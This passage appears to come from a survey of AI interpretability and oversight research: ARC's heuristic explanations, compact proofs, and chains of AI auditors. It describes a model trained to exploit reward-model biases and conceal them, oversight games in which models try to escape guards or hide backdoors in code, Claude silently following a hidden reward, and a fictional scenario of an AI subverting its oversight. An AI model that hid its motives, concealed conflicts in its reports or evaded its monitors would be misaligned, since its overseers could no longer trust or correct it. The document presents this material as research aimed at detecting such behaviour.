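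Knowledge of the model's structure can help. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each of which is true of one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure this, while about 3 million runs are enough to estimate the three conditions separately. The answer depends heavily on the claim that the conditions are independent, though. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

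The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It treats the parts of a system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relationship, and its estimate changes when someone points out another. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares this to reasoning about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but a tenth is the best guess without a known pattern.

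The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares the algorithm that reads these explanations to a proof verifier. But a verifier rejects a proof that has a gap, while a heuristic explanation can mislead even if every observation in it is true, because its author left another one out. If an AI system writes the explanation, developers need some assurance that the system searched thoroughly and reported what it found.

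ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", meaning made without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network has 10 yes-or-no inputs, and so 1,024 possible combinations, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 combinations someone tries. Sampling would put the average output at 1. A mechanistic estimator with a default guess of 0, and no explanation for the 1s, would count the untested combinations as 0 and put the average at 100/1,024, or about 0.1.

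That seems far too cautious for most purposes, but a deceptive model might behave well on every tested input and badly elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post from June 2026, therefore treats models differently from the outside world. Training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the outside world in this way. Under this approach, researchers can use samples to learn what users tend to ask, but not how the model will respond.

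A second use for heuristic explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes it as looking for strange events inside a network that might warn of a treacherous turn, when an apparently well-behaved model begins to act against people. For example, an AI that guards a diamond might be judged by a camera feed. The feed usually looks right because the diamond is there, but it could also look right because the AI has tampered with the camera. An algorithm with an explanation of the usual case could flag the second case as having a different cause, even if no person could follow either explanation.

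This would be very useful if it worked. But according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to turn the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold at ARC.

### Measuring an explanation by surprise

Without a human reader, researchers need another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In 2024 Jacob Hilton of ARC described a method called surprise accounting:

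total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The first term counts the choices and coincidences in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation. An explanation with a lower total is better.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each receive all eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

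| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 TRUE outputs is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, or 1 bit, for a total of 256 bits. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise falls to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106.25 bits.

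The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to describe and raises the chance of TRUE only to 78 percent, which barely justifies the added length. Together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, which takes 7 more bits, it shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two must then be TRUE, which completes the explanation. Hilton built the circuit by copying a random top half and negating it, so there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

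The score does not depend on a reader's opinion, and it penalises confabulation, because an invented detail takes bits to encode but explains nothing. The usual NLA reward has no such penalty.

However, the number of bits depends on which alternatives were possible. The figure of 1 bit for the final gate assumes that AND and OR were the only options and were equally likely. If all 16 two-input gates had been equally likely, the same observation would have counted as 4 bits. The difference matters little in a small circuit, but there is no agreed list of alternatives for the parts of a large trained network.

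### What ARC achieved in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable research goal, which is to build mechanistic estimators that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, that makes this possible. In an early version, the explanation could have contained the answer. The current version requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

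The first successes were on mathematical problems such as estimating the volume that remains after random planes cut away parts of a space. The main result came in May 2026, when *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presented a way to estimate the expected output of simple neural networks with random weights without running them on any inputs.

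A single neuron shows how that can work. Suppose its total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and it outputs the input if positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives the average output exactly:

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

An average over 10,000 random inputs would typically miss this by about 0.006.

In a full network, each layer combines many such outputs. The results are correlated and follow a bell curve only approximately, so Wu and colleagues track their means, covariances and further corrections, called higher-order cumulants, from one layer to the next. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a more accurate answer.

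For a network of width *n* and a target error ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The best new algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² if the depth is fixed and ε is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Sampling with *N* runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in *N*. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes came within 30 percent of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than 1 in *N*. The method often took longer than sampling in practice, because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware.

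The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. In June 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these methods. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers chose wider, shallower networks to make methods like ARC's more competitive.

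#### Trained networks

All of these networks had random weights. Training creates specific structure that the method does not track, and even tiny trained networks have proved very difficult. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

One of these models has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers explained its accuracy with a total surprise of about 40 bits, which they consider a full understanding. The largest model they think they more or less understand has 32 parameters.

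In a model with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out that 5 of the 16 neurons roughly compute the largest number so far in the input, leaving out certain positions. But they could not turn this into an estimate of the model's accuracy that was as good as sampling, and they say that doing so would be a major research breakthrough. People did most of this analysis, though ARC ultimately wants an algorithm to do it. There is little evidence yet that the approach can scale to frontier models, which have billions of parameters.

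In a 2024 experiment on small transformer language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* acknowledges that the method did not beat approaches that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

Finding an explanation may also require access to the training process. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training and record each structure as it forms.

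*Competing with sampling* suggests that this could take about as much computation as training, and considers that well worth it to avoid catastrophe. That may be right, but nobody knows how to do it. The Alignment Research Center says its researchers do not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

### Compact proofs

A proof avoids the main weakness of a heuristic explanation, because nobody can overturn it by pointing out something its author missed. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how understanding a network helps prove things about it. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved that each model was right on at least a certain share of inputs.

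The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. This proof gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long. A one-line proof can show only that the model is at least 0 percent accurate.

Understanding the model makes useful proofs between these extremes possible. The transformers attended most to the largest number and copied it to the output. Using this fact, a proof can check the numbers three at a time instead of four, which leaves about 64³, or 262,000, combinations. The proof uses worst-case bounds for everything left unchecked, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the model's real accuracy.

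Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism and usually gave looser guarantees, but the guarantees were tighter when the account of the mechanism was more faithful. Researchers can therefore use a proof's length and the tightness of its guarantee to measure understanding, without relying on anyone's impression of an explanation.

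Later work used this measure to test published explanations. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues studied small networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. Proofs based on earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee of accuracy. Proofs based on the paper's own explanation ran about three times as fast as checking every case, and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. A readable explanation can evidently seem convincing and still leave out too much to support a proof.

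The main obstacle to proving guarantees about larger networks is that trained weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. Suppose 100 of them can each shift a result by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is around 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the result in the same direction, for a total shift of 1. These allowances compound as the calculation passes through the network, until the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

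For this reason, the Alignment Research Center considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. Its researchers wrote a heuristic explanation of the same number-picking model, estimating the irregularities instead of assuming the worst. The resulting accuracy estimate was much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds were, but it had no guarantee.

### Replacing the network with a program

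Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose a way to avoid proving things about the network itself:

1. Developers train a neural network to discover how to do a task.
2. An AI system extracts what the network has learned and rewrites it as an ordinary program.
3. An AI system proves that the program meets a specification written by people.

People then run the program and discard the network. They don't have to trust the AI that did the extraction, because the proof is about the program they will run. If the extraction lost something, the program might do its task badly, but it would still meet the specification. Nobody has to read the proof either, because a checker can verify it. The checker can be small enough for many people to inspect, like the one for the proof language Metamath that takes about 350 lines of Python.

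AI systems have become far better at writing machine-checked proofs since 2023, so extraction now looks like the harder step. Eric Michaud, Isaac Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested extraction in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their system trained a small network on each task, simplified the network's internal states and searched for formulas that reproduced its behaviour. It produced a correct Python program for 32 tasks, 13 of which GPT-4 could not solve.

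People could have written all these programs themselves. Hendrycks's doubt about compressing terabytes of weights into a short summary also applies here, but less directly, because the proposal allows the program to be enormous and unreadable. Still, a program of billions of irregular rules could be as hard to prove things about as the original network.

### What the proof is about

When a small checker can verify a proof, people don't need to read the proof, but they still need to understand the statement it proves. This is easy for some properties. For example, a programmer can read and assess the statement that a program never sends data to an address outside an approved list.

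Honesty has no agreed formal definition. A developer might define it as agreement between a model's answers and a probe meant to read the model's beliefs from its activations. A proof of this agreement could be valid even if the probe actually tracked what a person would believe, which is the confusion between two kinds of reporter that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described. The proof would then guarantee something other than honesty, and a person would have to find the mistake in the definition because the proof checker can't detect it.

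Claims about the physical world raise a similar difficulty. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the world is only as good as the model of the world it is based on. Proving that an AI's advice cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus would require a formal model of the relevant biology and of what people might do with the advice.

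In reply, Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with requirements that are easier to formalise, such as hardware that provably will not run without valid cryptographic permission. A rule like this could limit what a dishonest AI can do without anyone having to define honesty. It is a sensible place to start, but a supervisor still would not know whether to believe what the AI says.

ARC's method doesn't require a written definition of catastrophe, only a program that labels outputs. *Competing with sampling* suggests building this program, the detector, from a team of AI models that investigate whether an output is suspicious. The method then estimates the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe. Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. ARC has a plan for this problem, but people would still be relying on another AI's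 judgement.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align models to. Its author favours an AI that defers to the user's later judgement on hard questions. This would require a formal way to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards such a target, but he thinks nobody will be able to test this for years.

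Estimates and proofs also address only the questions that someone has thought to ask. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clue in NLA explanations that led them to the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian. They could follow it up because it was readable. Mechanistic anomaly detection might raise an alarm in such a case without a readable explanation, but the investigators would still have to find out what caused it.

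## Chains of AI systems that interpret and check one another

When Claude answered English prompts in Russian, people read the NLA explanations themselves and searched the training data for the cause. In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, AI systems do nearly all of this reading. One model describes the target's activations, another reads the descriptions and writes a report, and a third decides whether the report is right. This lets developers run many more audits than they could read, but a mistake early in the chain can reach the end unnoticed.

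### An audit with three AI links

The target in this benchmark is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tries to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its developers first trained it on made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from a fondness for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The developers then taught the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the target knows about the biases and exploits them, not just list its odd habits.

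Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the job to a chain of AI systems:

| Link | What it receives | What it produces | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | An activation from the target | An explanation in English | Claims about the text, but not claims about motives |
| Auditing agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Explanations and the target's replies | A report | The report, against the explanations and replies |
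| Grader (Claude Opus 4.6) | The report and a rubric | A pass or a fail | The verdict, against the report |

In a typical successful run, the agent asks for a recipe, notices the chocolate, runs the NLA over the reply, and then finds an explanation that describes the habit as a known bias of reward models. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on similar general data found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that linked the habits to one another.

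Even with the NLA, the agent missed the hidden motivation at least 85 percent of the time. In an earlier blind test, three of four human teams found the hidden objective, using methods that included searching the training data. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

Some failures came from the agent rather than its tools. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for something like "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they seemed to expect the problem to come from later training and looked mainly there. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 target models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, describes a similar "tool-to-agent gap", in which an agent may fail to use the right hypothesis even when a tool's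 output points to it.

People check this chain mainly at the grader. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, and then used it for every run. They had also widened the rubric to accept evidence from the target's internals, because an earlier version gave too little credit to reports that used it. The match on 22 reports is limited evidence that the grader is accurate, because a grader that misjudged one report in ten would still get all 22 right about 10 percent of the time, and the researchers had tuned this one on the same reports. The pass rate of under 3 percent without NLAs suggests that the grader rarely passes a bad report, but it may find a bad report harder to reject if the report quotes an NLA on reward-model bias.

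Nobody can check the verbalizer's claims about motives in the same way. In the benchmark, the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted it, but an auditor of a new model doesn't have the answer in advance. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the same fake documents. Its statements about reward-model bias may have come partly from that training and not from the activation. This does little harm in the benchmark, because the auditor was looking for what the target had learned from those documents. But a verbalizer copied from a misaligned model would begin its training with the same hidden motive as its target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the reward for reconstruction may make a verbalizer report honestly even when the target would not.

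### What a chain does to information

Let *T* be a fact about the target, and suppose that each link sees only the message from the link before it:

*T* → *M*₁ → *M*₂ → *M*₃

A basic theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then guarantees that

*I*(*T*; *M*₃) ≤ *I*(*T*; *M*₂) ≤ *I*(*T*; *M*₁)

where *I*(*T*; *M*) is the number of bits that a message reveals about *T* on average. A link can preserve information about the target or lose it, but it cannot add information that it did not receive. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a corresponding result for AI judges stacked on top of one another. If each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, no later judge can draw a distinction that was missing from the first judge's input.

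Losses can build up quickly. Suppose the finding is a yes or a no, both equally likely at the start, and each link reverses what it received with probability 0.1. Two reversals cancel out, so after *n* links the finding is right with probability

½(1 + 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>)

| Number of links | Finding is right | Information left, out of 1 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 |
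| 5 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.01 |

A developer who tested each of these links separately would find it right nine times in ten, but might not realise how unreliable a chain of five would be.

An investigation that branches can also become unreliable. *Odds Law* (2026) considers a system that repeatedly splits a problem into parts, then combines the answers level by level. Suppose the system splits each problem in two, solves the smallest parts correctly 95 percent of the time, and combines correct answers properly 99 percent of the time. After three levels of splitting, the final answer is right only 62 percent of the time. *Odds Law* proves that such a system can stay reliable at any depth if and only if it has a verifier whose verdicts carry information about whether a step is right.

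The data-processing inequality limits the information available to a later link, but real models often fail to use all the information they have. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a single model handles its context badly enough, a well-designed team may recover more of the relevant information, though never more than the full context contains. So an extra link can be worth adding if it makes an existing explanation easier to use.

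Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, separate these two limits:

risk of a wrong decision = *V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

Here *H* is everything the decision-maker has received, *V*(*H*) is the lowest risk achievable with it, and *e*(*H*) is the extra risk from using it badly. Rereading the same reports can reduce only *e*(*H*), while going back to the original records can also reduce *V*(*H*). For example, a second auditor who rereads the NLA's explanations might correct the first auditor's reasoning, but if the explanations left out the motive, someone has to examine the target again.

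In a chain of AI systems, what each one should report may depend on whether the next can go back to the source. Ao and colleagues describe a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs an outside provider for the last one. A specialist who may send only one yes-or-no answer could report whether a particular provider is free, and a yes would complete the plan. The specialist could instead report whether any provider is free, and after a yes the coordinator would know which record to open. An explanation of an activation might also be more useful if it showed an auditor where to look next, provided the auditor can look there.

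### Going back to the target

AI interpreters can be much more reliable when each examines the target directly than when they pass findings along a chain. If three interpreters are each wrong 10 percent of the time and each passes its finding to the next, the last one is right 76 percent of the time. If all three examine the target directly and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time.

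In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps models in a chain to see the source again. They had 21 open models solve maths problems in stages, each a separate call to the same model. Later stages saw either only the previous stage's message or the original problem as well. Google's Gemma-3-12B lost the most accuracy in the main comparison. On the benchmark MATH-500, it solved 79.5 percent of problems in a single call, 15.0 percent in four stages with messages alone, and 55.5 percent in four stages when every stage could see the problem.

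On another set of problems, Bu and colleagues replaced nearly all the words of the original problem with blanks. The stages then did no better than with messages alone, so simply having more text did not explain the improvement.

The study also tested which stage should regain access to the original problem if only one can. In a pipeline with one message that left out important information, giving the problem to the stage after that message helped more than giving it to the stage before, for all seven models on both sets of problems. On MATH-500, giving it to the earlier stage was slightly worse than not restoring access at all. These were maths problems, but the result suggests that the reader of a condensed audit report needs access to the target more than the report's writer does.

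Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA explanations against the target model's own computation in a case where Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's output. They had rigged the tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. The graphs also showed Claude calculating the answer early and drawing on it more strongly than on the tool's result. This agreement is some evidence for the NLA explanations because the attribution graphs did not depend on the NLA's text.

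#### Human checks of random links

People cannot reread every message in a long chain, but they can check a sample. Checking a sample makes any single finding only slightly more reliable. In the earlier example with five links, if a person checks one link at random and corrects any mistake there, the finding is right 70 percent of the time instead of 66 percent.

Across many findings, the checks are more useful. Suppose one link falsifies 20 findings, and people examine each of its messages with a probability of 10 percent. The chance that they miss all 20 is

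0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

so they will probably catch at least one. A record of such checks also shows which link makes the most mistakes. In the pipelines that *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) tested, the great majority of failures that later stages could not repair began with a bad plan in the very first step. A uniform sample would show this pattern, and people could then concentrate on that step.

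Checking a sample works only where people can recognise a mistake. In their study of whether Claude knows it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader to decide whether an explanation mentioned a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent of them. This is good evidence that the grader classified the explanations as people would, but it does not show whether the explanations were right about Claude.

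### When the checkers make the same mistakes

A majority vote of three readers is right 97 percent of the time only if their mistakes are independent. Language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so their mistakes tend to coincide.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

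*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. A simulated panel whose judges had the same individual error rates but made independent mistakes was right about 94 percent of the time. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings, since people also disagree about many of the items, but Kohli found that human disagreement explained only about 7 percent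 of the gap.

Checkers that read activations might seem more independent than checkers that read text, because two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models. They measured false agreement, which occurs when two checkers accept the same false claim. If the checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

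false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two checkers each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, 1 percent of false claims would be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.28, that share would rise to 3.5 percent.

Linear probes on activations had a false-agreement rate of 9.1 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the models' text answers. The improvement came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 versus 0.25). Pairing models from different families didn't help much. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, false agreement rose slightly. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its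 accuracy than about who built it.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared mistakes without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. An auditor could try this on interpreters by asking them separately whether the target believes it is being tested and whether it believes it is in real use.

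The method cannot detect consistent mistakes. If a model accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" when the reverse is true, it is wrong about both claims but does not contradict itself. Probes trained on both halves of such pairs often made this mistake, so training an interpreter to be consistent could make its errors harder to find.

All the links in the auditing benchmark's chain are Claude models, which makes shared mistakes likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The benchmark limits this problem because the motive is planted and the grader's rubric contains the answer, but a real audit has no such rubric.

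Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models and detected no link between a model's capability and how far it fell short as a safety monitor, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

Repetition within one interpreter is even weaker evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, and they found that such claims were more often true. But one verbalizer generated all these explanations from similar activations, so a false claim can recur too.

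### Overseeing stronger models step by step

In some proposed chains, people start with a weak model they trust and use it to check a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, they use it to check an even stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would succeed.

In the study, language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. The study measured each model's general ability by its public chatbot rating and fitted curves relating skill in each role to that ability. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the final Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's, using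 the best number of steps.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time.

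Splitting a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If *G*<sub>*j*</sub> and *H*<sub>*j*</sub> are the skills of the Guard and the Houdini at step *j*, the chance of overall success is the product of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H*<sub>*j*</sub> − *G*<sub>*j*</sub>)/400</sup>)

over all the steps. Suppose a game favours Guards so strongly that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. A Guard facing a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability then has an even chance. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each with probability 0.76, and both with probability 0.58. With four steps, the chance of winning them all falls to 0.52. If the game doesn't favour Guards at all, a single step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent. Nested oversight therefore needs tasks on which checking is easier than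 deceiving.

In Debate and Wargames, extra capability helped Guards but gave Houdinis almost no benefit. In Backdoor Code, it helped Houdinis more, because more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, not because Guards found those working backdoors harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues ran games only for single steps of oversight. They calculated the success of longer chains by assuming that the steps are independent, which they acknowledge may not be true. For example, a deceptive model that gets past its Guard becomes the next Guard, and might then let other deceptive models through. The Houdinis were also ordinary models following instructions to deceive. The Guard could not read the Houdini's activations in any of the games, so the results don't show how much an interpreter would improve the Guard's odds.

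*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports better results for a different arrangement, in which weaker overseers restrict a stronger agent and the system keeps adjusting how strict they are. With a permitted violation rate of 10 percent, the actual rates were 9.7 percent on software tasks and 10.9 percent in the MACHIAVELLI test environment. The method's guarantee assumes that the system learns after each step how much harm the agent did, but someone looking for a hidden motive usually has no such feedback.

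#### A chain of successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, imagines how a chain of models might escape human control. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of increasingly capable AI agents. Its alignment team cannot tell whether one model is committed to honesty or has learned to be honest only about things people can check. The team lacks the interpretability methods it would need to find out conclusively. Later, Agent-4 quietly subverts its oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5, while fewer and fewer people manage the company's AI workforce.

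The *AI 2027* scenario is not evidence that this will happen. It describes its forecasting task as impossible but still worth attempting. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted to give other people something concrete to disagree with and build on.

With a series of successor models, unlike a single audit, human control can fail at any of several stages. Engels and colleagues point out that if failure at any stage is permanent, the chance of keeping control shrinks with every stage. If each generation passes on human control with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that seven generations in a row do so is 48 percent. An interpreter that works on one generation may also fail on the next. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for studies that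 follow models across several generations to find out whether explanations remain valid and whether review and control still work.

### How far to trust an opaque interpreter

Researchers disagree about how much to trust an interpreter that is as hard to understand as its target. One view is that trust should fall as a tool's complexity rises. For example, an NLA can invent a quotation, which a simple probe cannot do. People trust some very complex tools, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, but only because scientists have compared its predictions with experiments. No such comparison is available for the most serious questions about an AI model, such as whether it is scheming, so on this view complexity is the best available guide to how much people should doubt a tool's answers.

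The opposing view is that people should judge a claim by whether it can be tested, regardless of how complex the tool that produced it is. Simple tools can mislead too. In one case, a person read the weights of a small transformer directly and concluded that it had learned the rules for quotation marks and parentheses. A few test sentences showed that the model instead attended to the most recent bracket, without tracking how the brackets were nested.

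NLAs can produce testable claims. When Claude replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, the explanations had referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word did not cause the switch to Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by changing "vodka" to "champagne", and Claude still replied in Russian.

In a more demanding test, a system prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA explanations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those explanations and used the reconstructor to turn the change into a vector. Adding this vector to Claude's activations made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The result is somewhat fragile, because Claude's choice between odd and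 even depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

Tests like these are especially useful for chains, because when a claim correctly predicts something people can observe about the target, that success supports the claim however many models helped to produce it. Testing is weaker for scheming and deliberate underperformance, as some who favour it accept, because a model that hides its aims may behave well in every test. Proof checkers could remove the need to trust the models in the chain for claims that people can state formally, but nobody has yet formally stated the absence of a hidden motive. When a claim is about hidden motives, it makes sense to doubt a complex interpreter more than a simple one.

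### Whether each link must be harder to read

A chain can get longer without becoming more opaque. In the auditing benchmark, only the activation at the start passes between links in a form people can't read. The explanations, the report and the verdict are all in English.

Cost could push developers away from English. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) describes research in which agents exchanged messages in compact formats other than natural language, with comparable accuracy and up to 72.7 percent fewer tokens. Developers would save tokens each time one system passes a message to another, so longer chains give them more reason to switch.

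Messages in ordinary language may lose less information than they seem to, if the writer knows what to include. In one of Bu and colleagues' three-stage pipelines, an early stage had to list the numerical quantities in a maths problem. When Gemma-3-12B passed on only this list, its accuracy was 36.5 percentage points lower than when every stage could see the problem. When the researchers also told the stage to include every relationship between the quantities, the gap fell to 7.0 points. With a plain prose message that kept the relationships, the gap was 4.5 points. Most of the loss came from what the stage left out, and a better instruction in English recovered it.

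The auditing agent had not trained with the verbalizer, so it had no chance to learn a private code. Its successes are therefore modest evidence that the explanations it relied on used words in their ordinary sense. If developers trained the two together and rewarded the verbalizer for the agent's success, they would recreate the conditions in which languages drifted in the translation and picture games. They could reduce that risk by keeping the agent fixed, or by regularly replacing it with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output.

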